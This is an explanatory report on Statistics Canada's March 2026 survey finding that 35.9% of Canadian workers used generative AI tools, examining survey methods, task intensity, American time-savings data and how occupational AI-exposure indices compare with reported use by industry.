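# Generative AI use among Canadian workers: Statistics Canada's March 2026 figures

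## What did Statistics Canada ask, and what did it find?

In March 2026, 35.9% of Canadian workers reported using generative artificial intelligence (AI) tools in their main job or business in the previous 12 months. Statistics Canada published the figure on 30 July 2026 in its bulletin *The Daily*, in a release titled *Use of generative artificial intelligence tools among Canadian workers, March 2026*. Statistics Canada's *The Weekly Review, July 27 to 31, 2026* (2026) summarized the release a day later. The figure comes from a set of questions about AI that the agency added to the March Labour Force Survey, the monthly household survey that also produces Canada's official unemployment rate.

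The Canadian Press' *National employment numbers for March from Statistics Canada, at a glance* (2026) gives total employment that month as 21,051,400, and 35.9% of that is about 7.6 million generative AI users. The real number is probably a little lower, because the employment total includes workers aged 70 and over, whom the AI figure excludes.

### What the terms cover

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or speech on request. Roach (2026), in *Putting AI to work*, a note for the Alberta bank ATB, describes it as tools used to produce text, images or computer code. HRD's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year*, a trade press article on an earlier Statistics Canada study, gives ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini as examples. Such examples matter in a survey because people answering over the phone will recognise a product more readily than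 a definition. Statistics Canada's weekly summary paraphrases the March question rather than quoting it, so some of the borderline cases discussed below remain open.

Workers here are employed people aged 15 to 69, according to *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026), an article in the University of Calgary's student newspaper. Statistics Canada's *Guide to the Labour Force Survey* (2025) counts people as employed if, during a particular week, they did any work for pay or profit, or had a job but were away from it for reasons such as illness, vacation, family responsibilities or a labour dispute. This includes the self-employed, from owners of incorporated companies to babysitters without a business, and people who work without pay on a relative's farm or in a relative's firm. The 35.9% is therefore a share of a very broad group, in which a student who works one Saturday shift counts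 as much as a full-time engineer.

Statistics Canada defines the main job as the job a person usually works the most hours at. Someone who works 30 hours a week in a warehouse without using AI, and another ten writing advertisements with ChatGPT for their own small business, counts as a non-user because the warehouse is their main job.

Past-year use means having used a tool at least once in the main job or business during the previous 12 months, from about March 2025 to March 2026. Someone who started a first job in February 2026 had only a few weeks to use one at work. The figure includes only people employed at the time of the survey, so it excludes someone who used ChatGPT every day until a layoff in January and was still looking for work in March.

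### From awareness to use

According to Statistics Canada, 93.4% of workers reported being aware of generative AI tools. Over the previous 12 months, 41.6% had used at least one AI or automation technology in their main job or business, and 35.9% had used generative AI, by far the most common of these technologies. By subtraction, 5.7% had used some other AI or automation technology but not generative AI, and 58.4% had used none.

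What the other technologies are can be seen from a list that Statistics Canada used in an earlier survey of working conditions: natural language processing, voice recognition software, machine learning, machine vision, robotics, automated storage and retrieval, augmented reality and automated guided vehicles. If the March list was similar, some of its entries overlap. ChatGPT processes natural language and is a product of machine learning, so a worker who uses it could quite reasonably pick any of three headings. Errors of this sort have a ceiling, however. Even if every worker in the 5.7% had in fact used generative AI and reported it under another name, the share of users would rise to 41.6% and no further. (The ceiling does not apply to people who used a generative tool and reported no technology whatever.)

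Press accounts differ on what share of workers knew how generative AI could apply to their work. Liang reports that 93.4% of workers were aware of generative AI and that 51.5% were familiar with how it could apply to their current work, which reads as though both were shares of all workers. MobileSyrup's *1 in 3 Canadian workers have used generative AI* gives the 51.5% as a share of the workers who were aware of it. The second reading is probably right, because MobileSyrup also reports that 11.1% were not familiar with how the tools could apply to their work and 37.4% did not believe that they were applicable. The three shares add up to 100%, but if they were shares of all workers, they would add up to 93.4%.

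When the answers are converted to shares of the whole workforce, about 48% of workers knew how generative AI could apply to their jobs, 10% knew of it but not how it might apply, 35% thought that it did not apply, and 7% had not heard of it. Since 35.9% had used the tools at work in the past year, at least roughly 12% of workers saw how generative AI could apply to their jobs but had not used it there.

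### How the Labour Force Survey works

The survey samples dwellings. In every province except Prince Edward Island, where a single list of addresses is enough, Statistics Canada first selects small areas of roughly 100 to 400 dwellings and then draws dwellings from a list for each area. Interviewers ask about every civilian aged 15 or over who usually lives there. Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, March 2026* (2026) gives a sample size of approximately 65,000 households, representing over 100,000 respondents each month.

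The survey uses a rotating panel. Each selected household stays in it for six months, and the agency staggers these stays so that about one-sixth of the households are replaced each month. The agency does this to make change easier to measure. Since the other five-sixths remain in the next month's sample, a shift in employment is less likely to reflect a change of respondents.

Each month's questions about work refer to a single week, which in March 2026 was 15 to 21 March. Statistics Canada normally collects responses over the following ten days, which would place the interviews between 22 and 31 March. Households answer in person, by telephone or through an electronic questionnaire.

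Statistics Canada gives each respondent a weight so that the sample represents the country. Where it samples 2% of households, each household starts with a weight of 50 because it represents 50 households. Statisticians then adjust the weights to account for households that did not respond and to match known population totals by age, gender and region. The 35.9% figure is calculated with these weights, so it is an estimate for the whole workforce.

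The AI questions supplement the regular questionnaire, under an arrangement that Pantel and Camara (2024) describe in *Labour Force Survey initiatives under Statistics Canada's Disaggregated Data Action Plan*. Statistics Canada began collecting supplementary data regularly in April 2020, when it needed to know about absences and working from home during the pandemic, and made this a standing program in January 2022. Topics change from month to month and have included childcare, training, the cost of living and people's intention to leave their jobs. To limit the burden on households, the supplement goes only to those in their second to fifth month in the survey, or two-thirds of the sample. Eligibility can also depend on labour force status. For example, only employed people receive questions about working from home. The agency then reweights the answers so that the smaller group represents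 the full population.

### Who answered in March 2026, and for whom

Pantel and Camara describe the program as it stood in 2022. If the agency kept the same design in 2026, about 67,000 of the roughly 100,000 respondents were in households that received the supplement. About 61% of Canadians aged 15 and over were employed that month, so the supplement would have covered roughly 40,000 workers. This is an estimate because the weekly summary doesn't give the number of respondents, and it assumes that the supplement covered every worker in a household. If only one member of each household answered, the number would be perhaps half as large.

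The most important open question about the quality of the data is whether one person could answer for another. This is normal practice in the main survey, where one knowledgeable member of the household usually answers for everyone because repeat calls to reach each person would cost too much. Statistics Canada says these "proxy" answers make up about 65% of the information it collects. The method is sensible for the survey's usual purposes, because most people know whether their spouse has a job and roughly what hours they work. They are much less likely to know whether their spouse used a chatbot to edit a report last autumn.

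Pantel and Camara do not say whether the supplement allows proxy answers. The March questions give some reason to think that workers answered for themselves, since a relative could hardly report how familiar a worker is with the uses of generative AI in their job. If proxies were allowed, they likely lowered the figure, because a relative who has never seen the worker use the tool will tend to answer no. The effect could be large. If proxies gave 65% of the answers and missed one user in five, the survey would pick up only 87% of users, and a reported 35.9% would correspond to a true share of about 41%. Some proxies would err in the other direction, for instance by assuming that any software developer must use AI, but there would probably be fewer of these.

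The survey excludes residents of institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, full-time military personnel, and people who live on reserves or in similar Indigenous communities in the provinces. Together these groups make up about 2% of the population aged 15 and over. The national figure also excludes the three territories (Yukon, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut), which the agency surveys on a different rotation, with interviews every three months over two years, and reports separately. These exclusions have little effect on the national percentage. If the survey had included the 2% and found no users among them, the result would have fallen by less than one percentage point. However, the 35.9% provides no information about AI use on reserves or in the North.

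The reason for the upper age limit of 69 may be practical. To spare people aged 70 and over repeated interviews, the agency interviews them only in their first month and reuses their answers for the next five. A supplement that goes out in months two to five would therefore miss them.

Non-response is a larger worry than any of these exclusions. Before the pandemic, about 10% of eligible households failed to respond in a typical month; since March 2020, the average has been between 25% and 30%. The agency compensates by giving more weight to households in the same area that did respond, assuming that they do not differ significantly from those that didn't. There is no obvious way to check that assumption for AI use. Busy professionals, who use the tools a lot, may be hard to reach by telephone, which would make the figure too low. But it is equally possible that people at ease with computers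 are more likely to complete the electronic questionnaire, which would make it too high.

### Sampling error and confidence intervals

Because the agency questioned a sample of workers, a different sample would have produced a slightly different percentage. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true percentage. The usual standard is 95%, which means that if the agency repeatedly drew new samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 out of 100 intervals would contain the true percentage.

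Statistics Canada published such intervals for its earlier survey of working conditions, in which 22.1% of workers had used generative AI. The interval ran from 21.4% to 22.9%, or about three-quarters of a percentage point on either side. For the 35.9% the weekly summary prints no interval, but the textbook formula gives an idea of its size. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* answers yes, the margin on either side is

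1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at 0.359 and *n* at 40,000, the margin is about half a percentage point. The Labour Force Survey is not a simple random sample, however. People in the same household or neighbourhood tend to be alike, so these 40,000 people provide less information than 40,000 picked independently. Even if they provided only as much as 10,000 picked independently, the margin would be just over 0.9 points and the interval would run from about 35% to 37%. Allowing for sampling error, the share would still be just over one in three.

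Estimates for small groups are less precise. Pantel and Camara give the example of Statistics Canada's estimates of how many members of racialized groups had jobs in Newfoundland and Labrador. In December 2021, the estimate was 8,600 people, based on 55 respondents, with a 95% interval from 4,600 to 12,000. A month later, the agency moved the question on racialized groups into the main questionnaire, and the number of respondents rose to 92. The estimate was then 8,200, with an interval from 6,800 to 9,500. The larger sample alone would have narrowed the interval by only about a quarter; the new weighting introduced with the change probably accounts for most of the remaining narrowing. A figure for AI use in one age group within one type of occupation deserves similar caution, even when it comes from the same survey as a very precise national total.

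Comparisons also need care because both figures are subject to error. In its monthly employment releases, Statistics Canada focuses on differences that are statistically significant at the 68% level. This is a much looser test than the 95% level, so some of those differences may not be significant at 95%.

A confidence interval accounts only for the chance error that comes from surveying a sample instead of everyone. It would be just as narrow if half the respondents had misunderstood the question. Assessing that kind of error requires considering what people might have had in mind when they answered.

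### Borderline cases

Under the definition of past-year use, a worker who asked ChatGPT to draft one email in April 2025 and never opened it again counts as a user. Global News' *1 in 3 Canadian workers have used generative AI tools, StatCan says* paraphrases the finding in the same terms, as tools used in the main job or business "in the past 12 months", with no reference to frequency. Such cases make the figure too high as a measure of habitual use, and they are not rare, since about a quarter of users reported only minimal use. Forgetting lowers the figure, because some people will not remember a single email eleven months later and will answer no, although others may recall something from early 2025 and place it inside the 12 months.

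A search engine that displays an AI-written summary above its results is harder to classify. The worker reads text from a generative model without having asked for it, which is arguably not use under a definition that requires a request. Respondents had to decide for themselves, and most probably did not think of a web search as using an AI tool. If reading such summaries should count, the 35.9% is too low, possibly by a wide margin, because so many jobs involve looking things up. If it should not, respondents who said yes with only search summaries in mind inflated the figure, and there must be some. One reader who commented on the Global News report attributed the whole result to AI that "pops up when you use the computer".

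Autocomplete is a milder version of the same problem. Few people would report using a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, a feature older than the current generation of tools. An email program that offers to finish a paragraph, or a programming tool that writes the next twenty lines of code, is much closer to what the question was meant to measure. Programmers will generally know that they are using generative AI, but office workers who accept a suggested sentence may not, and the answers of those who don't realize it lower the figure.

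Tools built into office software probably make the reported share too low, though they could cause errors in either direction. HRD lists Microsoft Copilot among its examples of generative AI, and a worker who knows the name will answer correctly. But a worker can also press a button marked "summarize" after a video meeting without connecting it with AI, and is then likely to say no. The opposite mistake, a yes from someone who has a Copilot icon on the screen but has never clicked it, seems less common. More use will go unreported if software companies add such features quietly.

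Finally, some workers conceal their AI use, which can only lower Statistics Canada's figure. *Nearly half of Canadian workers feel guilty using AI at work*, in Canadian HR Reporter, describes a private survey in which 34% of workers admitted hiding their AI use from their employer. If Statistics Canada's figure is roughly right, that share cannot hold for the whole workforce, because almost all of the country's users would have to be hiding their use. The private survey presumably drew on a group in which AI use is far more common. A household survey has an advantage over one that reaches workers through their employers, because the interviewer calls at home and the employer never sees the answers, which Statistics Canada undertakes to keep strictly confidential. Still, a worker whose company forbids ChatGPT may not want to admit using it to a government interviewer, and a relative who answers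 for the worker may not know about it.

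## How much of their work do users do with generative AI?

Most users rely on generative AI for a limited part of their job. Statistics Canada asked workers who had used the tools in the previous 12 months "for what proportion of tasks" they currently used them in their main job or business. The questionnaire, which appears in *Labour Market Indicators* (2026), lists four answers: almost all tasks, most tasks, some tasks and almost no tasks.

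Roach reports the share of users who gave each answer. Multiplying that share by 35.9%, the proportion of workers who had used generative AI, gives the share of all workers who gave that answer.

| Uses generative AI for | Share of users | Calculation | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no tasks | 24.9% | 0.359 × 24.9 | 8.9% |
| Some tasks | 63.5% | 0.359 × 63.5 | 22.8% |
| Most tasks | 8.0% | 0.359 × 8.0 | 2.9% |
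| Almost all tasks | 3.6% | 0.359 × 3.6 | 1.3% |
| No use in the past year | | 100 − 35.9 | 64.1% |

Workers who used generative AI for most or almost all of their tasks made up 11.6% of users and about 4% of the workforce, or somewhat under 900,000 people. About fifteen times as many workers had not used it at all. Roach describes the 3.6% as using AI "for everything", and MobileSyrup says "every task", but the answer on the questionnaire was almost all of their tasks.

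The lowest category, "almost no tasks", probably includes some people who had stopped using generative AI. The question was about current use, and this was the closest option for people who had tried the tools earlier in the year and given them up.

The middle category, "some", has a different weakness. Each household chooses one member to complete the questionnaire "on behalf of the entire household", so relatives probably answered for many workers. Someone estimating how many tasks a spouse uses AI for would naturally guess "some".

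### Tasks, frequency and hours

The share of tasks a person does with generative AI does not measure how often they use it. A payroll clerk who has ChatGPT reword one email every morning uses it daily, but would reasonably answer "almost no tasks". A retired engineer who consults a few days a month, and drafts nearly everything with AI on those days, uses it for almost all tasks but only a few times a month.

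MobileSyrup mixed up the two measures when it reported that 11.9% of respondents made broad use of AI tools and used them daily. The correct share for most or almost all tasks is 11.6% of users, not of all respondents, and the tasks question did not measure daily use. Statistics Canada asked about frequency separately, with answers ranging from daily to a few times a year, but neither its weekly summary nor Roach's note gives the results, which could be quite different from those on tasks. In the United States, Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 52% of workers use AI and 15% use it daily, according to the polling firm Gallup, so over a quarter of users there use it every day.

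The share of tasks for which workers use AI can also differ from the share of their working time they spend using it. A teacher might divide her job into ten tasks and use AI for four of them: letters to parents, quiz questions, reading lists and staff meeting minutes. If those four take three hours of a 40-hour week, she uses AI for 40% of her tasks but at most 7.5% of her hours. A programmer might use it only to write code, but spend 25 hours a week on that task. Both would probably choose "some tasks".

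People also divide up their work differently. One nurse may count paperwork as a single task, while another may count a dozen kinds of form. The questionnaire doesn't define a task or specify where "some" ends and "most" begins. For a rough sense of how much the meaning of "some" matters, suppose that "almost no tasks" means 5% of a person's tasks, "most" 70% and "almost all" 95%. If "some" means 10%, Canadian workers, including non-users, use generative AI for about 6% of their tasks on average. If "some" means 50%, the average is about 15%.

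### What American surveys find about hours

The most detailed figures on hours come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used since August 2024 to track generative AI. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), about 5,000 people now answer each quarter, recruited from the 15 million members of Qualtrics's commercial survey panel. The economists copy many questions word for word from the US government's monthly employment survey so that they can check their results against it, and they weight the answers to match the population by age, education, occupation and other characteristics.

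Paid members of an online panel may be more comfortable with computers than other people, and weighting cannot fully correct for that. In response to this concern, the economists mainly point out that their figures for ChatGPT use closely match those from a survey that sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access.

In May 2026, 45% of employed respondents said they used generative AI for their job. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the other main results for the second quarter of 2026. In the previous week, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work, so about one user in eight had not. Of all work hours, 6.3% were assisted by AI and 2.2% were saved by it.

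To measure time saved, the economists ask people who used AI in the previous week how much longer the same work would have taken without it. Respondents choose from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four, and people who didn't use AI that week are counted as saving no time. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the data series behind the blog post, the share of work hours saved rose from 1.4% in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

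These percentages are averages over all workers, including the majority who did not use AI that week. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, a user with a 40-hour week works with AI assistance for roughly 6.4 hours and saves about 2.2 hours, or about 20 minutes per assisted hour.

The figure for assisted hours is the less certain of the two. Using late-2024 data, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) gave only a range in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, estimating that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of work hours. The FRED series gives a single figure, 4.1%, for roughly the same period.

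Sources also differ on whether individual users are doing more with the tools. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are using them more, but Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work have been flat since November 2024. The blog's own numbers mostly support Bick and colleagues. The share of adults using AI in a given week grew by about 39% and the share of assisted hours by about 54%, so new users account for most of the increase.

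Other estimates of time saved vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about a third of workers who had used AI in the last week said they completed tasks one to two hours faster, similar to the 2.2 hours above. ITIF, a Washington think tank, summarized the November 2024 wave of the economists' survey in *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025). Among those who had used AI in the past week, 20.5% reported saving four hours or more, compared with 33.5% of those who had used it daily.

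In Canada, the small-business lobby group CFIB states that small and medium-sized firms using generative AI gain an average of 2.05 hours a day and invest 0.97 hours. The net gain of just over an hour a day seems to be for the whole business, so it would be small in a firm with ten employees. If it applied to each user, it would be more than double the American figure.

A cautious estimate for Canada can be based on the American savings per user, about 5.5% of working hours. If all of the 35.9% of Canadian workers who used generative AI saved that much, the total would be about 2% of Canadian work hours, or nearer 1.5% if those who used it for almost no tasks saved nothing. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the American rate comes from people who had used the tools within the past week, while the Canadian share includes anyone who had used them within the past year.

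### Why time saved may not become output

American output would be about 2% higher than without the tools if workers put every saved hour into equally productive work, and unchanged if they spent all the saved time on longer breaks. The survey does not establish how people used the time, so it cannot show where in this range the actual effect falls.

The answers are also guesses, because workers have to imagine doing last week's work without AI. Someone who has not written a report unaided for a year has little to compare with. People who enjoy using a tool may also overestimate how much time it saves them, or forget the time they spent correcting its mistakes.

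Time saved with AI may not raise measured productivity, which is output divided by hours worked. An employee who finishes her work at three but stays at her desk until five has worked the same hours and produced the same amount. If she spends those two hours improving her work, her employer benefits, but statisticians will record the gain only if it shows up in what the firm sells. They often value public services at what they cost to provide, so better lesson plans in a public school may not appear in the statistics. Some savings also just shift work to other people, as when a manager drafts a long memo in five minutes and thirty people have to read it.

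Bick and colleagues set out the link between use and output in a simple model. The proportional gain in output is

Σ *ω*ₜ*a*ₜ*g*ₜ,

a sum over all tasks *t* in the economy. Here *ω*ₜ is the task's share of all work, *a*ₜ is the share of the people doing the task who use AI for it, and *g*ₜ is the proportional increase in their productivity on it. The model leaves out bottlenecks. If AI lets an engineer produce twice as many designs but the one inspector who approves them works at the same pace, the formula registers a gain although the firm completes no more projects. The FRED Blog is suitably careful here and suggests only that generative AI could appear in the productivity statistics in the years ahead.

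### Marginal tools, or a few tasks that matter?

Among Canadian workers who use generative AI, 88.4% use it for some of their tasks at most, which fits the view that it is still marginal at work. American data also fit this view. Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a US government database, and asked which ones they performed and which of those AI regularly helped with. The share of workers who regularly used AI for a task they performed exceeded 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks, and it did not exceed 70% for any task. The economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow". Based on assisted hours, they estimate that Americans do nearly 94% of their work without generative AI.

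But the number of tasks people do with AI is a poor guide to how much it adds to output. If one task makes up 10% of all work, and half the people doing it use AI and become twice as productive, the economists' formula gives a gain in output of 0.10 × 0.5 × 1, or 5%. Now suppose twenty tasks each make up 1% of all work, and half the workers use AI for them but become only 5% more productive. The total gain is 0.5%. A worker who uses AI only for the task in the first example would tell Statistics Canada that she uses it for some tasks, or even almost none.

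There is evidence that people use AI for substantial parts of their jobs. Bick and colleagues found the highest rates of use for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3%), preparing research reports (60.7%), designing integrated computer systems (59.5%) and analysing data for trends (57.5%). These tasks are close to the core of an analyst's or systems designer's job.

It is harder to establish how much the tools contribute to such tasks. *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by the research group Epoch AI, found that AI rarely performs most or all of a task. Workers reported saving time on 53% of the tasks where it did, but on only 37% of those where it handled a part. They used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and heavily reworked only 5%. This could mean that the outputs were good or that workers did not check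 them closely.

Generative AI tools look marginal for the economy as a whole, but not for many of the people who use them. Saving two hours a week is noticeable for an individual, even though it averages out to about 2% of everyone's working time.

Low-intensity use may also be a stage that users pass through. Bick and colleagues compared current users in similar jobs and found that those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks (the average worker performs 4.7). Keen people tend to start sooner, so this alone does not prove that experience leads to wider use. The economists also predicted each person's AI use from how often other workers used it for the same tasks. A rise of ten percentage points in use on a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5.4 to 7.0 points on a given task. This is better evidence of learning, but it assumes that people inclined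 towards AI do not have more AI-friendly duties than others in the same broad occupation.

Average hours can stay flat even as users learn in this way, because newcomers who use the tools only a little keep pulling the average down. It isn't known whether this is happening in Canada, because Statistics Canada's previous survey of working conditions recorded only whether people had used the tools in the past year, not how much. The 63.5% who answered "some tasks" in March 2026 probably include both beginners trying out ChatGPT on their emails and people who have long used it for the two or three tasks it does well.

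## Which jobs use it most, and are they the ones rated most exposed to AI?

Generative AI use varies about fourfold between industries. According to MobileSyrup, it was most common in the 12 months to March 2026 in professional, scientific and technical services (65.6% of workers), which include law firms, engineering consultancies and software contractors. The next highest rates were in finance, insurance, real estate, rental and leasing (59.2%) and educational services (53.0%). The lowest were in transportation and warehousing (21.1%), agriculture (17.5%) and accommodation and food services (16.3%).

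Reporting the figures to a decimal place makes the order of the lowest-ranked industries look more certain than it is. Agriculture employs few people, and if 500 of them answered, the margin of error would be more than three percentage points either way. Farm workers could easily use generative AI less than restaurant and hotel workers do. The gap between education and transportation is more than 30 points, which is too large to be sampling error.

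Generative AI users were already concentrated in a few industries in Statistics Canada's earlier survey of working conditions. Hahmann and Lovei's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that three industries had 25% of the workers in 2024–25 but 49% of the users. Since 22.1% of all workers used the tools, that implies about 43% of workers in those three industries did, compared with about 15% elsewhere.

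### Use by occupation

Workers are assigned to an industry by their employer's business, so a hotel's bookkeeper counts under accommodation and food services, and a law firm's receptionist under professional services. Rates by occupation should reveal more about which kinds of work people use AI for, because occupation describes what the worker does.

According to Roach, managers were the most likely to report using generative AI, at 75.1%, and tradespeople and transport and equipment operators were the least likely, at 14.7%.

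The 75.1% figure for managers calls for some caution. Statistics Canada's weekly summary has no rates by occupation, and Roach doesn't specify which managers the figure covers, although running a restaurant and running a bank are very different jobs. It is also much higher than the rate in the earlier survey. HRD reports that management occupations were at 38% in that survey, while natural and applied science occupations had the highest rate, at 49%.

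American results make a high rate for managers believable, though not quite as high as this one. Bick and colleagues find the most use in management and professional occupations, especially in business, finance and computing, and the least in personal services. But only one in six of the detailed occupations in their data has a rate above 70%, so an average of 75.1% across all managers would be unusually high there too.

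### How the exposure index works

Economists predicted which jobs AI would affect before surveys could measure who used it. Statistics Canada relies on one such prediction, an index of AI occupational exposure (AIOE) that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. It measures how much the abilities an occupation needs overlap with what AI can do. Statistics Canada researchers Mehdi and Morissette (2024) applied it to Canadian jobs in *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada*.

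The index uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes more than 1,000 occupations and lists 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. Each ability *j* has ten scores, one for how closely it relates to each of ten applications of AI, including language modelling. Their sum, *A*ⱼ, is the ability's overall exposure to AI.

The next step is to average the ability scores for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in it. O*NET supplies two numbers for this: the prevalence *L*ⱼᵢ of ability *j* in occupation *i*, and its importance *I*ⱼᵢ. The exposure of occupation *i* is

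AIOEᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ⱼ*L*ⱼᵢ*I*ⱼᵢ / Σⱼ *L*ⱼᵢ*I*ⱼᵢ.

An invented example with only two abilities shows how this works. Suppose that written comprehension has an AI score of 7 and manual dexterity a score of 4. In a records clerk's job, written comprehension has a prevalence of 4 and an importance of 5, so its weight is 4 × 5 = 20. Manual dexterity has 2 for both, so its weight is 4. The clerk's exposure is

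(7 × 20 + 4 × 4) / (20 + 4) = 6.5.

For a carpenter, swap the two weights. The result is (7 × 4 + 4 × 20) / 24 = 4.5.

Because the formula divides by the total weight, an occupation doesn't score higher just for needing many abilities. Averaging over 52 abilities also makes occupations' scores more alike, and the Canadian scores all lie between about 5 and 7. Small differences in the underlying judgements can therefore move an occupation a long way up or down the ranking.

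### Adding complementarity

A high exposure score could mean that AI will help a worker or take over the work. To separate these possibilities, Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund added a second score in 2023, for complementarity. They reasoned that some jobs are less suited to AI working unsupervised. For instance, patients and defendants may insist that a human doctor or judge make the final decision, however good the software is.

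The complementarity score, *θ*, combines six components, each on a scale that goes up to 100. Five come from O*NET's descriptions of working conditions and the sixth from its rating of how much preparation a job requires.

| Component | What it measures | Why it might favour keeping a person |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face contact, public speaking | AI may miss the subtleties of dealing with people in person |
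| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes and for others' health | Difficult decisions may need human judgement |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, physical closeness to others | Machines that cope with varied surroundings could be costly |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions | Serious errors call for human oversight |
| Routine | Little existing automation, unstructured work | AI would need to be more advanced to work alone |
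| Skills | Education and training required | Expertise helps people to instruct AI and use its output |

The researchers calculate *θ* by averaging the six scores and dividing by 100. If the records clerk scores 60 for communication, 40 for skills and 50 for each of the other four, the average is 50 and *θ* is 0.50.

Pizzinelli and colleagues then use *θ* to reduce the exposure score:

adjusted AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × (1 − *w*(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₘᵢₙ)).

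Here *θ*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest complementarity score of any occupation, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. If *θ*ₘᵢₙ is 0.40 and *w* is 1, the clerk's adjusted exposure is 6.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 5.85. A doctor with the same exposure of 6.5 but a *θ* of 0.70 drops to 6.5 × (1 − 0.30) = 4.55. If *w* is 0.5, the two scores are about 6.2 and 5.5, and if *w* is 0, both remain at 6.5. No data determine the right value of *w*, so the size of the gap between the clerk and the doctor depends partly on the researcher's choice.

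Most components of the complementarity score measure how hard it would be to do without a person, and only the skills component has much to do with how useful AI would be to a worker. Firefighters have high complementarity, for example, although chatbots are not much help in fighting fires. "Protected from replacement" therefore describes a high score better than "assisted by AI", particularly for low-exposure jobs.

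### From scores to three groups

Mehdi and Morissette group occupations by splitting the exposure and complementarity scores separately at the median, the value that half of occupations exceed. This grouping does not use the adjusted index, so the choice of *w* does not affect their results. The medians are about 6.0 for exposure and 0.6 for complementarity. In the invented example, the clerk falls into the high-exposure, low-complementarity group and the doctor into the high-exposure, high-complementarity group.

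The two splits produce four groups. Mehdi and Morissette merge the two with low exposure, which leaves three categories. The merged category includes firefighters, plumbers and carpenters, whose jobs have high complementarity, as well as welders, labourers and food servers, whose jobs have low complementarity. Statistics Canada used the same three categories in its March 2026 release. Liang reports the share of workers in each category who had used generative AI. The next table combines these shares with Mehdi and Morissette's estimates of the number of employees in each category in May 2021.

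| Group | Examples | Share of employees, 2021 | Used generative AI, March 2026 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high complementarity | Doctors, nurses, teachers, engineers | 29% | 53.8% | 15.6 points |
| High exposure, low complementarity | Retail sales, office support, accounting, software development | 31% | 45.9% | 14.2 points |
| Low exposure | Skilled trades, service jobs, first responders | 40% | 14.2% | 5.7 points |

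The contributions add up to 35.5%, close to the 35.9% that Statistics Canada reports for all workers. An exact match would be surprising, because the 2021 shares come from the census and cover only employees aged 18 to 64, which leaves out the self-employed and the youngest and oldest workers in the March survey. The mix of jobs has also changed since May 2021, when many restaurants and hotels still had few customers because of the pandemic. Moving three percentage points of the workforce from the exposed groups to the low-exposure group would lower the total by about one point.

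The close match helps confirm the press figures and the arithmetic, but it doesn't test the index, because the rates would average out to the national figure however the workforce was divided.

The differences between the groups provide evidence about the index. About half of workers in high-exposure occupations had used generative AI in the past year, compared with one in seven in low-exposure occupations. Roach's 14.7% for trades and transport fits the low-exposure rate well, since Mehdi and Morissette classify all transport operators and nearly all tradespeople as having low exposure. By this calculation, high-exposure jobs account for about 84% of all users.

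Complementarity makes much less difference. Among high-exposure occupations, the rate of use is only 7.9 percentage points higher where complementarity is high, and managers may account for most of that gap. Mehdi and Morissette place 87% of management employees in the high-complementarity group. If managers make up 30% of that group and 75.1% of them use generative AI, the rate for everyone else in it would be about 45%, practically the same as in the low-complementarity group. Doctors, nurses, teachers and engineers as a whole would then be no more likely to use the tools than accountants, office staff and shop assistants.

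The groups are broad, and use differs within them for reasons other than the work. Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* notes gaps by age and gender even within the same group.

The low-exposure group's 14.2% also shows that low exposure does not rule out use. The index is based on the abilities that matter most in an occupation, but nearly every job has some paperwork. A plumber, for example, may use ChatGPT to write a quote. Self-employed tradespeople have more paperwork than employees, and the March survey includes them, but the 2021 estimates do not.

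### Does exposure explain the differences between industries?

Mehdi and Morissette also show how each industry's employees divide among the three groups, which makes a further test possible. If workers in each group used generative AI at that group's national rate wherever they worked, an industry's overall rate would depend only on its mix of groups. In professional, scientific and technical services, 57% of employees are in the high-exposure, low-complementarity group, 35% in the high-exposure, high-complementarity group and 8% in the low-exposure group. The expected rate is

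0.57 × 45.9 + 0.35 × 53.8 + 0.08 × 14.2 = 46.1%.

The table gives the results for the industries with the highest and lowest use.

| Industry | Employees in high-exposure jobs, 2021 | Expected use | Reported use, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 92% | 46% | 65.6% |
| Finance, insurance, real estate, rental and leasing | 78–98% | 42–48% | 59.2% |
| Educational services | 92% | 49% | 53.0% |
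| Transportation and warehousing | 34% | 26% | 21.1% |
| Agriculture | 22% | 22% | 17.5% |
| Accommodation and food services | 11% | 18% | 16.3% |

(The ranges for finance and real estate arise because the census figures treat them as two industries. The exposure figures for agriculture include forestry, fishing and hunting.)

The index correctly separates the top three industries from the bottom three, but it understates the gap between them. Use is higher than expected in all three leading industries and lower than expected in all three at the bottom. Based on the mix of exposure groups, expected use is 28 points higher in professional services than in accommodation and food services. The reported gap is 49 points, so the mix accounts for a little over half of it.

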